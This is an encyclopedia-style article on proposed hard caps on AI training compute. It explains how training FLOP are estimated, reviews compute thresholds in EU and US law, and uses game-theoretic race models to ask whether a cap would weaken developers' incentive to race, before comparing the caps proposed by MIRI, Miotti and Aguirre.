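# Hard caps on training compute and the incentive to race in AI development

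## Training compute, caps and capability tests

A hard cap on training compute is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Hard caps have only been proposed so far. Governments have instead set compute thresholds above which developers are required only to report to them or assess risks. Developers compete to build the most capable model, and advocates argue that a cap would limit what the winner could gain and so weaken each developer's reason to hurry. Critics respond that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, that better methods will allow more capable models to be trained within any fixed cap, and that a cap would be hard to enforce.

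### How developers train and run a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a long, general phase called pretraining. In post-training, they refine the model on smaller, chosen datasets and through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from people or an automatic check. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference.

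Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication. A single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model, excluding those used to run it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is a rate rather than a total.

For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

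C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. The six is the work per parameter per token. Producing the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working back from the error to a correction takes about four more. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), a post on the data blog of the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, works through the case of 100 billion parameters and one trillion tokens:

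6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The same model would have to process about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in European law. The formula needs a correction for the many recent models that activate only some of their parameters for each token.

Inference skips the correction step, so it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from the model in the example takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, or one three-billionth of the compute used in training. But if 300 million users each ask one question a day, the service uses as much compute in ten days as training did. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that total inference compute for widely used systems can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

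Developers seldom publish a model's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on, so outsiders often estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, the rated speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the arithmetic typical of training. If 100,000 of them run for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

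### How much compute the largest models take

*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, lists Epoch AI's estimates for successive OpenAI models. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development.

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
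| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most advanced of their day) has grown fivefold a year since 2020 across all developers. It has doubled every 5.2 months and risen about 10,000-fold. Compute for OpenAI's recent models has grown more slowly. GPT-6 Astra took about 48 times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have meant 125 times as much. GPT-6 Astra still took about twice as much as Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model whose training run Epoch AI had listed as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

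All these figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, based on little more than company comments suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. It labels its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, as speculative. The range for that model is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so nobody outside the company could say with confidence whether it is above or below 10^26 FLOP.

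According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pretraining run, leaving out test runs and post-training. Under the EU's AI Act, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

### Why developers keep buying more

Developers pay for this growth because of an empirical pattern they call a scaling law. As compute, parameters and data increase together, a model's prediction error on text it has not seen falls smoothly enough that companies can forecast a large run's error from small runs. To illustrate the improvement, Bhatia gave three OpenAI models the same opening about what Albert Einstein is known for. GPT-1 continued with a pointless telephone call between Albert and a woman named Veronica. GPT-2 produced an encyclopedia entry full of mistakes, including that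 Einstein studied physics in Vienna. GPT-3.5 gave a mostly sound summary of his work. The comparison does not isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI also changed its data and methods between models.

A model's practical abilities improve less evenly than its prediction error falls. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement until the answer is exactly right. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* accepts that the scoring matters but argues that real-world success is often all-or-nothing too, since a sum is either right or wrong. In either case, regulators can predict the error curve much more reliably than the arrival of a particular dangerous skill.

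### Thresholds, tests and caps

A compute threshold allows large training runs but attaches duties to them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the model's developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

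Two states have since written the same threshold, 10^26 operations, into law. California's governor vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers of models above the threshold to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

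As training compute grows, these thresholds cover more models. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is about a hundred times the European threshold. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will have passed that level by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The AI Act allows the Commission to update the European threshold but, as Ansari points out, gives no formula for doing so. Some researchers have already recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP.

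A capability test evaluates the model instead of the training run that produced it. Testers might check whether the model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or carry out AI research by itself. Under a law or company policy, the result then determines whether the developer may train the model further, use it or release it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, but has no statutory power to require these tests.

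A hard cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute, whatever capability tests show. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement with such a cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

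Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 requires the developer to file documents but allows the run. A capability test also lets the developer train the model, though it may stop partway to test an unfinished version, and what happens next depends on the result. If the model passes, the test does not prevent a run ten times larger the next year. A hard cap of 10^26 prohibits the run, even if the developer has a clean safety record with smaller models.

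### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Regulators count FLOP because dangerous capability, their main concern, is hard to measure in time. MIRI points out that people learn what a model can do only once it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that the model has, and laboratory scores may not carry over to real use. Developers choose how much compute to use, and an engineer who knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) can work out the total before training starts. A company is therefore unlikely to cross a compute limit by accident, though it might cross a capability limit that way.

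Large runs also need equipment that is hard to hide. Ansari lists three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. It is detectable because training draws a great deal of power, excludable because governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and quantifiable. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP if they ran at their full rated speed throughout. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would take five years. The expense of large runs also helps lawmakers, because a high threshold leaves universities and small companies alone. However, Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

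The standard criticism is that training compute is only loosely related to risk, and that the relation keeps changing. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relation is too uncertain and changes too fast for thresholds of the present kind to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is less critical. It proposes using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and choosing safeguards based on other evidence. The Institute for Law and AI's article takes much the same position, and recommends that any threshold include a mechanism for updating it. One reason for updating is that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability each year.

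Recent models at least partly support the critics. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. GPT-5 itself took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this largely to OpenAI putting its effort into post-training, where an extra dollar then bought more improvement. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before they answer, even though Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute for the whole period since 2020. A thousandfold difference in compute still separates models very well, as the Einstein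 answers suggest, but a twofold or threefold difference may not separate them at all.

This looseness matters more for a cap than for a threshold. A badly placed threshold means needless paperwork for one developer or a missed review of another, whereas a badly placed cap bans a harmless and useful model or permits a dangerous one. MIRI accepts that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and concludes that the limit should sit well below today's largest models. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Such a limit would also forbid safe models, and MIRI acknowledges that the lost value could be huge if the limit is too low.

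### The race and its prize

In an AI race, two or more developers, whether companies or states, each try to reach more capable AI before the others, so how fast and how carefully each one works depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Bhatia describes today's companies as racing in roughly this sense, driven by a belief that more compute and data will yield more powerful AI. The prize of a race is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. In a commercial race, that may be market share and profit; between states, it may include military advantage. The prize can be small even when the technology is very valuable. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 95, the prize is 5, and losing matters little. If the loser instead gets nothing, the prize is 100, and each side has a strong reason to cut corners on safety to get there first.

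## Why a ceiling on compute could weaken the motive to race

The argument that a hard cap would calm an AI race has four steps:

1. Rivals race for the prize.
2. Much of the prize comes from models that would take far more compute to train than today's.
3. A cap that binds every rival puts those models out of everyone's reach.
4. Being first is then worth less, so each rival has less reason to hurry or to take risks.

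Aguirre (2025) points out in *How to not build AGI* that it is very hard for anyone to stop alone, even if many people want to stop. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.) The argument for a cap responds to this problem, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call a collective action problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the report that contains MIRI's draft agreement. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It then disputes that case, partly because the upside of racing may be smaller than racers think. Advocates of a cap want to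 reduce the actual upside.

The claim that the prize lies in much larger models is the hardest of the four to establish. Scaling laws and developers' continued spending on compute support it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* reports a prediction that would strengthen it further: if models became able to improve themselves fully, Anthropic expects that available compute would almost entirely set the pace of progress. However, some of that compute would be used for experiments and for running AI researchers, which a cap on training runs might not limit. Grok 4, which had an unusually large training run, is a recent counterexample to the claim.

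### A race as a contest

Economists have a simple model of rivals who spend resources on winning a prize. In the contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one side spends x, its rival spends y and the prize is V, the first side's expected payoff is:

V × x / (x + y) − x

One more unit of spending brings in V × y / (x + y)², and a side keeps spending until this falls to 1, the cost of the unit. Identical rivals spend the same amount, so x = y, the condition becomes V / 4x = 1, and each side spends V/4.

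When two sides compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25, wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average. If each spent only 1, their chances would be the same and each would come out 49 ahead, but a side that holds back while the other spends does worse. If a compute cap puts 80 of the 100 out of reach, each side spends 5 to compete for the remaining 20, so total spending falls from 50 to 10 without any rule about spending. In an AI race, spending can stand for haste and skipped safety work as well as money.

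### Why a capability test works differently

A capability test can delay the prize or attach a condition to it. Suppose a test delays the winner by a year, and the rivals value money a year from now 10 percent less than money today. The prize of 100 is then worth 90, and each side spends 22.5 instead of 25. If the winning model also has a one-in-five chance of failing permanently, in which case nobody collects the prize, each side spends 18. The test reduces spending somewhat, but anyone who passes still collects the full 100.

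The developer has also already paid for the training run by the time it knows the result, and its powerful model will earn nothing unless it passes. Under a cap, the developer knows before it buys any chips that it is not allowed to carry out the run.

Tests may also miss models that a company keeps to itself. A developer can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, gaining much of the benefit of being ahead before any release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each speed up or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of that research. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes the slowdown harder to sustain.

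Testing need not leave this gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access to frontier companies, including their training processes. Amodei states that pacing does not mean halting training. His outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that companies should automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Such a rule would directly reduce the value of an internal lead.

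Evaluators do not necessarily slow anyone down, though. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the accord with a model of three competing labs, each of which divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A lab that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

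In Gan's model, when every lab is made to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the labs respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up. The odds of winning depend only on differences in arrival dates, so a test that delayed every lab by the same number of months would not reduce the reward for a head start. The percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took the starting 75 percent from an AI Futures Project scenario.

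If regulators tested models and permanently banned every one above a certain level of capability, nobody could gain from building such a model. The ban would also target the danger more directly than a limit on FLOP. The AI Futures Project considers measuring capability with a combined index, and recommends including private tests so that companies cannot easily game it. Such a ban depends on measuring capability reliably, whereas a compute cap depends on compute remaining a good guide to capability.

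### Capping effort and capping the prize

Rivals may spend the same amount under a spending limit as they would for a smaller prize, but their motives to spend more will differ. Suppose a law limits each of two rivals to spending 10 in a contest for a prize of 100. Both spend the full 10, and each has a reason to cheat because one more unit would bring in 2.5. If there were no limit but the prize were only 40, both would again spend 10, but neither would want to spend more because one more unit would bring in only what it costs.

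The rivals would prefer the spending limit, which leaves each of them 40 ahead on average, compared with 10 under the smaller prize. Companies may therefore welcome an agreement to slow down together but oppose one that takes away what they are racing for.

A compute cap limits both effort and the prize, because nobody can put more than a fixed amount of computation into a model and nobody can own the models that would need more. The balance between the two effects depends on how much of the prize's value comes from models above the cap. If those models account for 80 of the 100, the prize falls to 20, and each side chooses to spend only 5. If they account for 20, the prize is still 80, and each side would like to spend 20. In that case, a cap that held each side to 10 would be restraining them against their incentives, since spending one more unit would bring in 2.

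Gan's model limits effort through a common rule on the share of compute that labs may devote to capability research, rather than on total FLOP. The best such rule for the labs as a group cuts that share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent. This lengthens from 18 months to 69 months the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. But the rule doesn't shrink the prize, so each lab would still gain by speeding up again.

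Gan also shrinks the prize without imposing any rule. The prize is initially worth three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. When the prize is reduced to equal that amount, labs choose to put 8.4 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 percent. The smaller prize reduces the danger much less than the common rule does, but no lab would gain by changing its own allocation alone.

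The reason lies in the condition for slowing down. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the risk of catastrophe, by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With Gan's values (N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5), the result is about 8.3 percent a month. Halving π lowers it to 4.5 percent, so the labs accept delays they would otherwise have refused.

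Because π is a share, a cap that cut the prize and the labs' other value in the same proportion would leave it unchanged. The labs would have less to win but also less to lose in a catastrophe, and in Gan's model they would race as before.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model that leads to a similar conclusion. Two firms push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good, and every advance carries a risk of disaster. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the percentage gain in profit from going further has fallen to the rate of disaster risk. Halving the profit at every level of technology would not change that percentage, but removing the extra profit from the highest levels would lower it. A cap would do this if those levels required more compute than it allowed.

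### Closer rivals and less safety

A cap also narrows the gap between rivals, because compute is one source of their differences in capability. In an early formal model of an AI race, a narrower gap makes the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

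The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. It is also the prize for winning, since a team receives e more when its own AI works than when a rival's does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, because the AI works only with probability s, so the expected gain is ε × e × s/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the safety level at which no team wants to change:

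s = μ / (e × n)

When the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. For two teams, it gives these results:

| Case | Spread of capability (μ) | Prize (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Cap halves the spread only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Cap halves the spread and the prize | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Cap halves the spread and quarters the prize | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |

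Equalising capability without shrinking the prize makes rivals cut more safety. The cap helps only if it shrinks the prize by a larger proportion than the spread of capability. The same is true when every team knows every other team's capability. The leading team then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, because if it were any more cautious, the runner-up could profitably overtake it. If the lead halves while the prize stays the same, the leader's safety level also halves.

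*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a different remedy, a commitment by AI firms to share extremely large profits. This commitment can shrink the prize without narrowing the gap between rivals, so in this respect it is better than a compute cap. It would do less to shrink a military prize, which states cannot share in the same way.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single choice, and teams cannot agree to slow down or respond to one another over time. A compute cap would also leave differences in methods, data and staff, so it might narrow the gap only a little. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that harms only themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved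 in a simple race with safe and unsafe choices. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. If real developers behave like this, a cap that keeps the laggard within reach could remove one cause of recklessness while adding the one that Armstrong and colleagues identified.

The models also differ on whether information about rivals makes a race safer, which matters because inspectors enforcing a cap would reveal something about each rival's resources. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when nobody knows any capabilities and 67 percent when everybody knows them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, rivals who learn too slowly that the other has stopped may never stop. The results differ because Fudenberg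 and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Developers under permanent inspection could too, so that result seems more relevant to a cap.

### How a cap can raise total spending

Another objection comes from research on lobbying. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (1998) study two lobbyists who want the same political favour. The one who spends more always wins, and neither gets the money back. Economists call this an all-pay auction. Suppose the favour is worth 10 to the stronger lobbyist and 4 to the weaker one. Without a cap, the weaker lobbyist spends nothing 60 percent of the time, because the stronger one can easily outbid it. This lets the stronger lobbyist spend only 2 on average. The weaker one averages 0.8, so expected total spending is 2.8.

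With a cap just below 2, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outbid a rival who spends the maximum, and a tie gives each of them an even chance of winning. The weaker lobbyist values winning at 4, so an even chance is worth 2, slightly more than the cap. Both lobbyists therefore always spend the maximum, and total spending rises to nearly 4.

| Cap on each lobbyist | Expected total spending | Stronger side's chance of winning |
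|---|---|---|
| None, or between 2 and 4 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Just below 2 | Nearly 4 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |

A low cap can also attract new competitors. If a third lobbyist values the favour at 3, a cap just below 1 makes it worthwhile for all three to spend the maximum, for a total of nearly 3. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation forward. In AI, a cap intended to slow the race would then encourage weaker developers to compete harder.

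This result depends on the all-pay auction's rule that the side spending more wins everything, however small its lead. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, proved that the result does not hold in a lottery contest of the kind Tullock described. With the same valuations of 10 and 4, the two sides in a lottery spend about 2.04 and 0.82 without a cap, or 2.86 in total. Under a cap of 1.5, the weaker side raises its spending to 0.95, but the total falls to 2.45. Commercial AI is probably closer to the lottery, since more compute improves a developer's chances without guaranteeing the best product. A race for a decisive military advantage may be closer to the auction.

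Even in the auction, a cap can raise total spending only if the rivals value the prize unequally. The auction's cap also leaves the prize unchanged, whereas a compute cap is supposed to shrink it. Under any cap, total spending cannot exceed the weaker side's valuation. If the cap also lowers both valuations by 30 percent, from 10 and 4 to 7 and 2.8, total spending cannot rise above the 2.8 spent without a cap, and a larger reduction guarantees that it falls. The risk that a cap raises spending is therefore serious if the cap barely reduces the prize, but not if it removes most of it.

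Several follow-up papers test how robust the effect is. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending once the rivals' valuations are known, but always lowers the spending expected before they are known. That is encouraging for regulators, who would have to choose a compute cap without knowing exactly what the prize is worth to each developer. Che and Gale (2006), in a reply also called *Caps on Political Lobbying*, discuss a finding by Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein that a cap has no effect if exceeding it raises costs only gradually. A compute cap with small fines might therefore change little. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows that the outcome also depends on who wins when both sides spend the maximum. AI developers would try to break such ties with better algorithms, data or other inputs the cap did not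 limit.

### Customers and decisive advantages below the cap

AI companies may be able to get much of what they are racing for without exceeding the cap. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes them as racing for market share and investors' money, and mentions Anthropic's claim that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. The customers in that market would still exist under a cap, and the first company to offer the best permitted model might win many of them.

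The value of reaching the cap first depends on how easily customers switch. Suppose one developer reaches it six months before its rival. Without a cap, the developer could use those six months to start on a larger model and stay ahead. With a cap, the rival eventually trains a model with the same compute. If customers switch freely, the leader has gained six months of extra profit. If contracts and habits keep customers with the first product, the six-month lead could determine who dominates the market for years.

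The level of the cap matters too. Leading developers have already passed MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, so they could not race to reach it. A cap of 10^28 would be about ten times the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would take about 17 months to reach that cap, and they might go faster if they expected the first developer there to keep its customers. Once they had all reached the cap, they could still compete on price and reliability. Advocates of a cap need not object to that competition unless it brings more dangerous capabilities.

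A decisive advantage below the cap would damage the argument much more. If a permitted model could automate AI research or give one state a military lead, winning would matter as much as before. The rivals would also be more evenly matched, as in the row of the earlier table where the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to become more capable over time, so their draft restricts algorithm research as well as compute.

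A cap weakens the motive to race less if the sides think a decisive advantage might still lie below it. Suppose each side in the Tullock contest sees a 30 percent chance that the full prize of 100 can be won below the cap, and otherwise expects a prize of 20. The expected prize is 44, so each side spends 11. That is less than half of the original 25 but more than twice the 5 it would spend if it were sure that the cap had removed the larger prize. A lower cap would reduce the chance that a decisive advantage lies below it.

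### When the argument holds

The argument works best for a race towards a capability that clearly needs more compute than the cap allows. The cap must reduce the difference between winning and losing by a larger proportion than it reduces the leader's advantage in capability, and by more than it reduces the total value the rivals would lose in a disaster. A race for customers is less likely to meet these conditions, unless customers can switch easily and the cap is near or below the compute that leading developers already use.

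The cap also has to apply equally. *Allocation Games with Caps* finds that unequal caps in an all-pay auction can significantly increase the players' efforts, so a cap with exemptions for favoured companies or countries could intensify the contest. Developers must also be unable to win the same prize with other inputs, and must expect to lose more than they gain from a secret run above the cap. Finally, rivals have to expect the cap to last, because a developer that expects it to end in a year still has a reason to prepare for the original prize.

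## Proposed caps: the limits and what counts towards them

A lower cap removes more of the prize for winning the race, and the limits in the main proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. Two proposals would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 in 2022. Another would cap it at 10^27, roughly the level of GPT-6 Astra. The proposals also differ on whether the limit should change over time, who may exceed it and which computation counts.

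### Ceilings on the size of a training run

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He proposed a ceiling on the compute that anyone, including governments and militaries, could use to train an AI system. He gave no figure for the ceiling, but he wanted governments to lower it over the years as training methods became more efficient.

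How fast such a ceiling falls matters as much as where it starts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability drops threefold each year. A ceiling that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell at the same rate would be about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP after four years. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed could do that much computation in nine days.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty under which states would ban both civilians and armies from training, possessing or using models above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, which might include outside audits and estimates of the probability of an accident. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much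 compute they use. The parties would review the limits at least once a year, and Miotti expects the limits to fall as algorithms improve.

A companion report, Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), gives reasons for setting the cap at 10^24. This was around the compute used to train ChatGPT, and most AI development needs far less. GPT-4 had already scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, and several prominent researchers expected AGI within a few years. These reasons support a low limit, but they don't explain why it should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. The report allows one exception, a multinational research consortium that could train larger models in a secure facility. States could let the consortium build powerful systems once it had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. Miotti states flatly that the cap would end the corporate race.

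Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human (2025) sets a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. It also limits the rate at which an AI system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, since heavy inference can also make a system more powerful. About 100,000 H100s at full rated speed would reach that rate and would need 116 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. The ceiling was above every known model when the essay came out, but GPT-6 Astra has since come close to it.

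Aguirre mainly aims to prevent a runaway process that ends in superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. For that danger he relies on strict legal liability for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality. Developers could escape the strictest liability by keeping their compute to a tenth of the caps or less. The United States would start by asking companies to halt runs above the caps, then negotiate with China and other countries that host advanced chipmaking. An international agency could later lower the caps to offset better algorithms, or raise them if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety.

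### The three numbers in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 sets three limits. Each is easiest to picture as time on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster an owner could keep outside monitored facilities. Together, those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Limit (FLOP) | Rule above the limit | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run | About a week |
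| 10^23 | No post-training | 73 days |
| 10^24 | No training of any kind | Two years |

At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 18 days and one of 10^23 FLOP would take six months. MIRI chose 10^22 so that hobbyists and people using computers for other purposes would not break the rules by accident. A developer planning a larger run would have to hand over its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. According to MIRI's 2026 *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the agreement's technical body could pause it if the model began to look dangerous.

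Post-training has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP because people could keep using and refining models from before the agreement, including models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. If the general limit of 10^24 FLOP applied to post-training too, a company could add ten times as much reinforcement learning to a model that was already very capable. 10^23 FLOP is about one ten-thousandth of the compute that OpenAI has already put into GPT-6 Astra.

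A limit of 10^24 FLOP is low even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120B about five times. MIRI adds that, as of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A training run at the limit would cost about $1 million, assuming Nvidia B200 chips rented at October 2025 prices and doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a higher range for runs of roughly this size, up to tens of millions of dollars for hundreds or a few thousand rented chips. By either estimate, many companies could afford to train the largest legal model. Wealth would then be much less of an advantage, but there could be more serious competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues'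 model, more competitors means less safety unless the prize shrinks enough to compensate.

MIRI admits that its cap is a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods that exist when the agreement starts. Scaling laws offer little help in choosing the number, because they hold only for fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. The draft also restricts algorithm research, to keep the cap low enough for longer.

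The draft has no schedule for lowering the limits. Its technical body could change them, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for up to 30 days. The parties would review the agreement every three years. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lets a two-thirds majority of a larger council authorise runs above 10^24 for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

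| Proposal | Ceiling (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-6 Astra | Direction over time | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | No figure | – | Down | None |
| Miotti | 10^24 | About a thousandth | Down, with yearly reviews | One multinational consortium |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | About the same | Down for better algorithms, up for proven safety | None until states agree to lift the cap |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | About a thousandth | Up or down as the evidence changes | Approved uses such as medicine |

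### What counts as one model's compute

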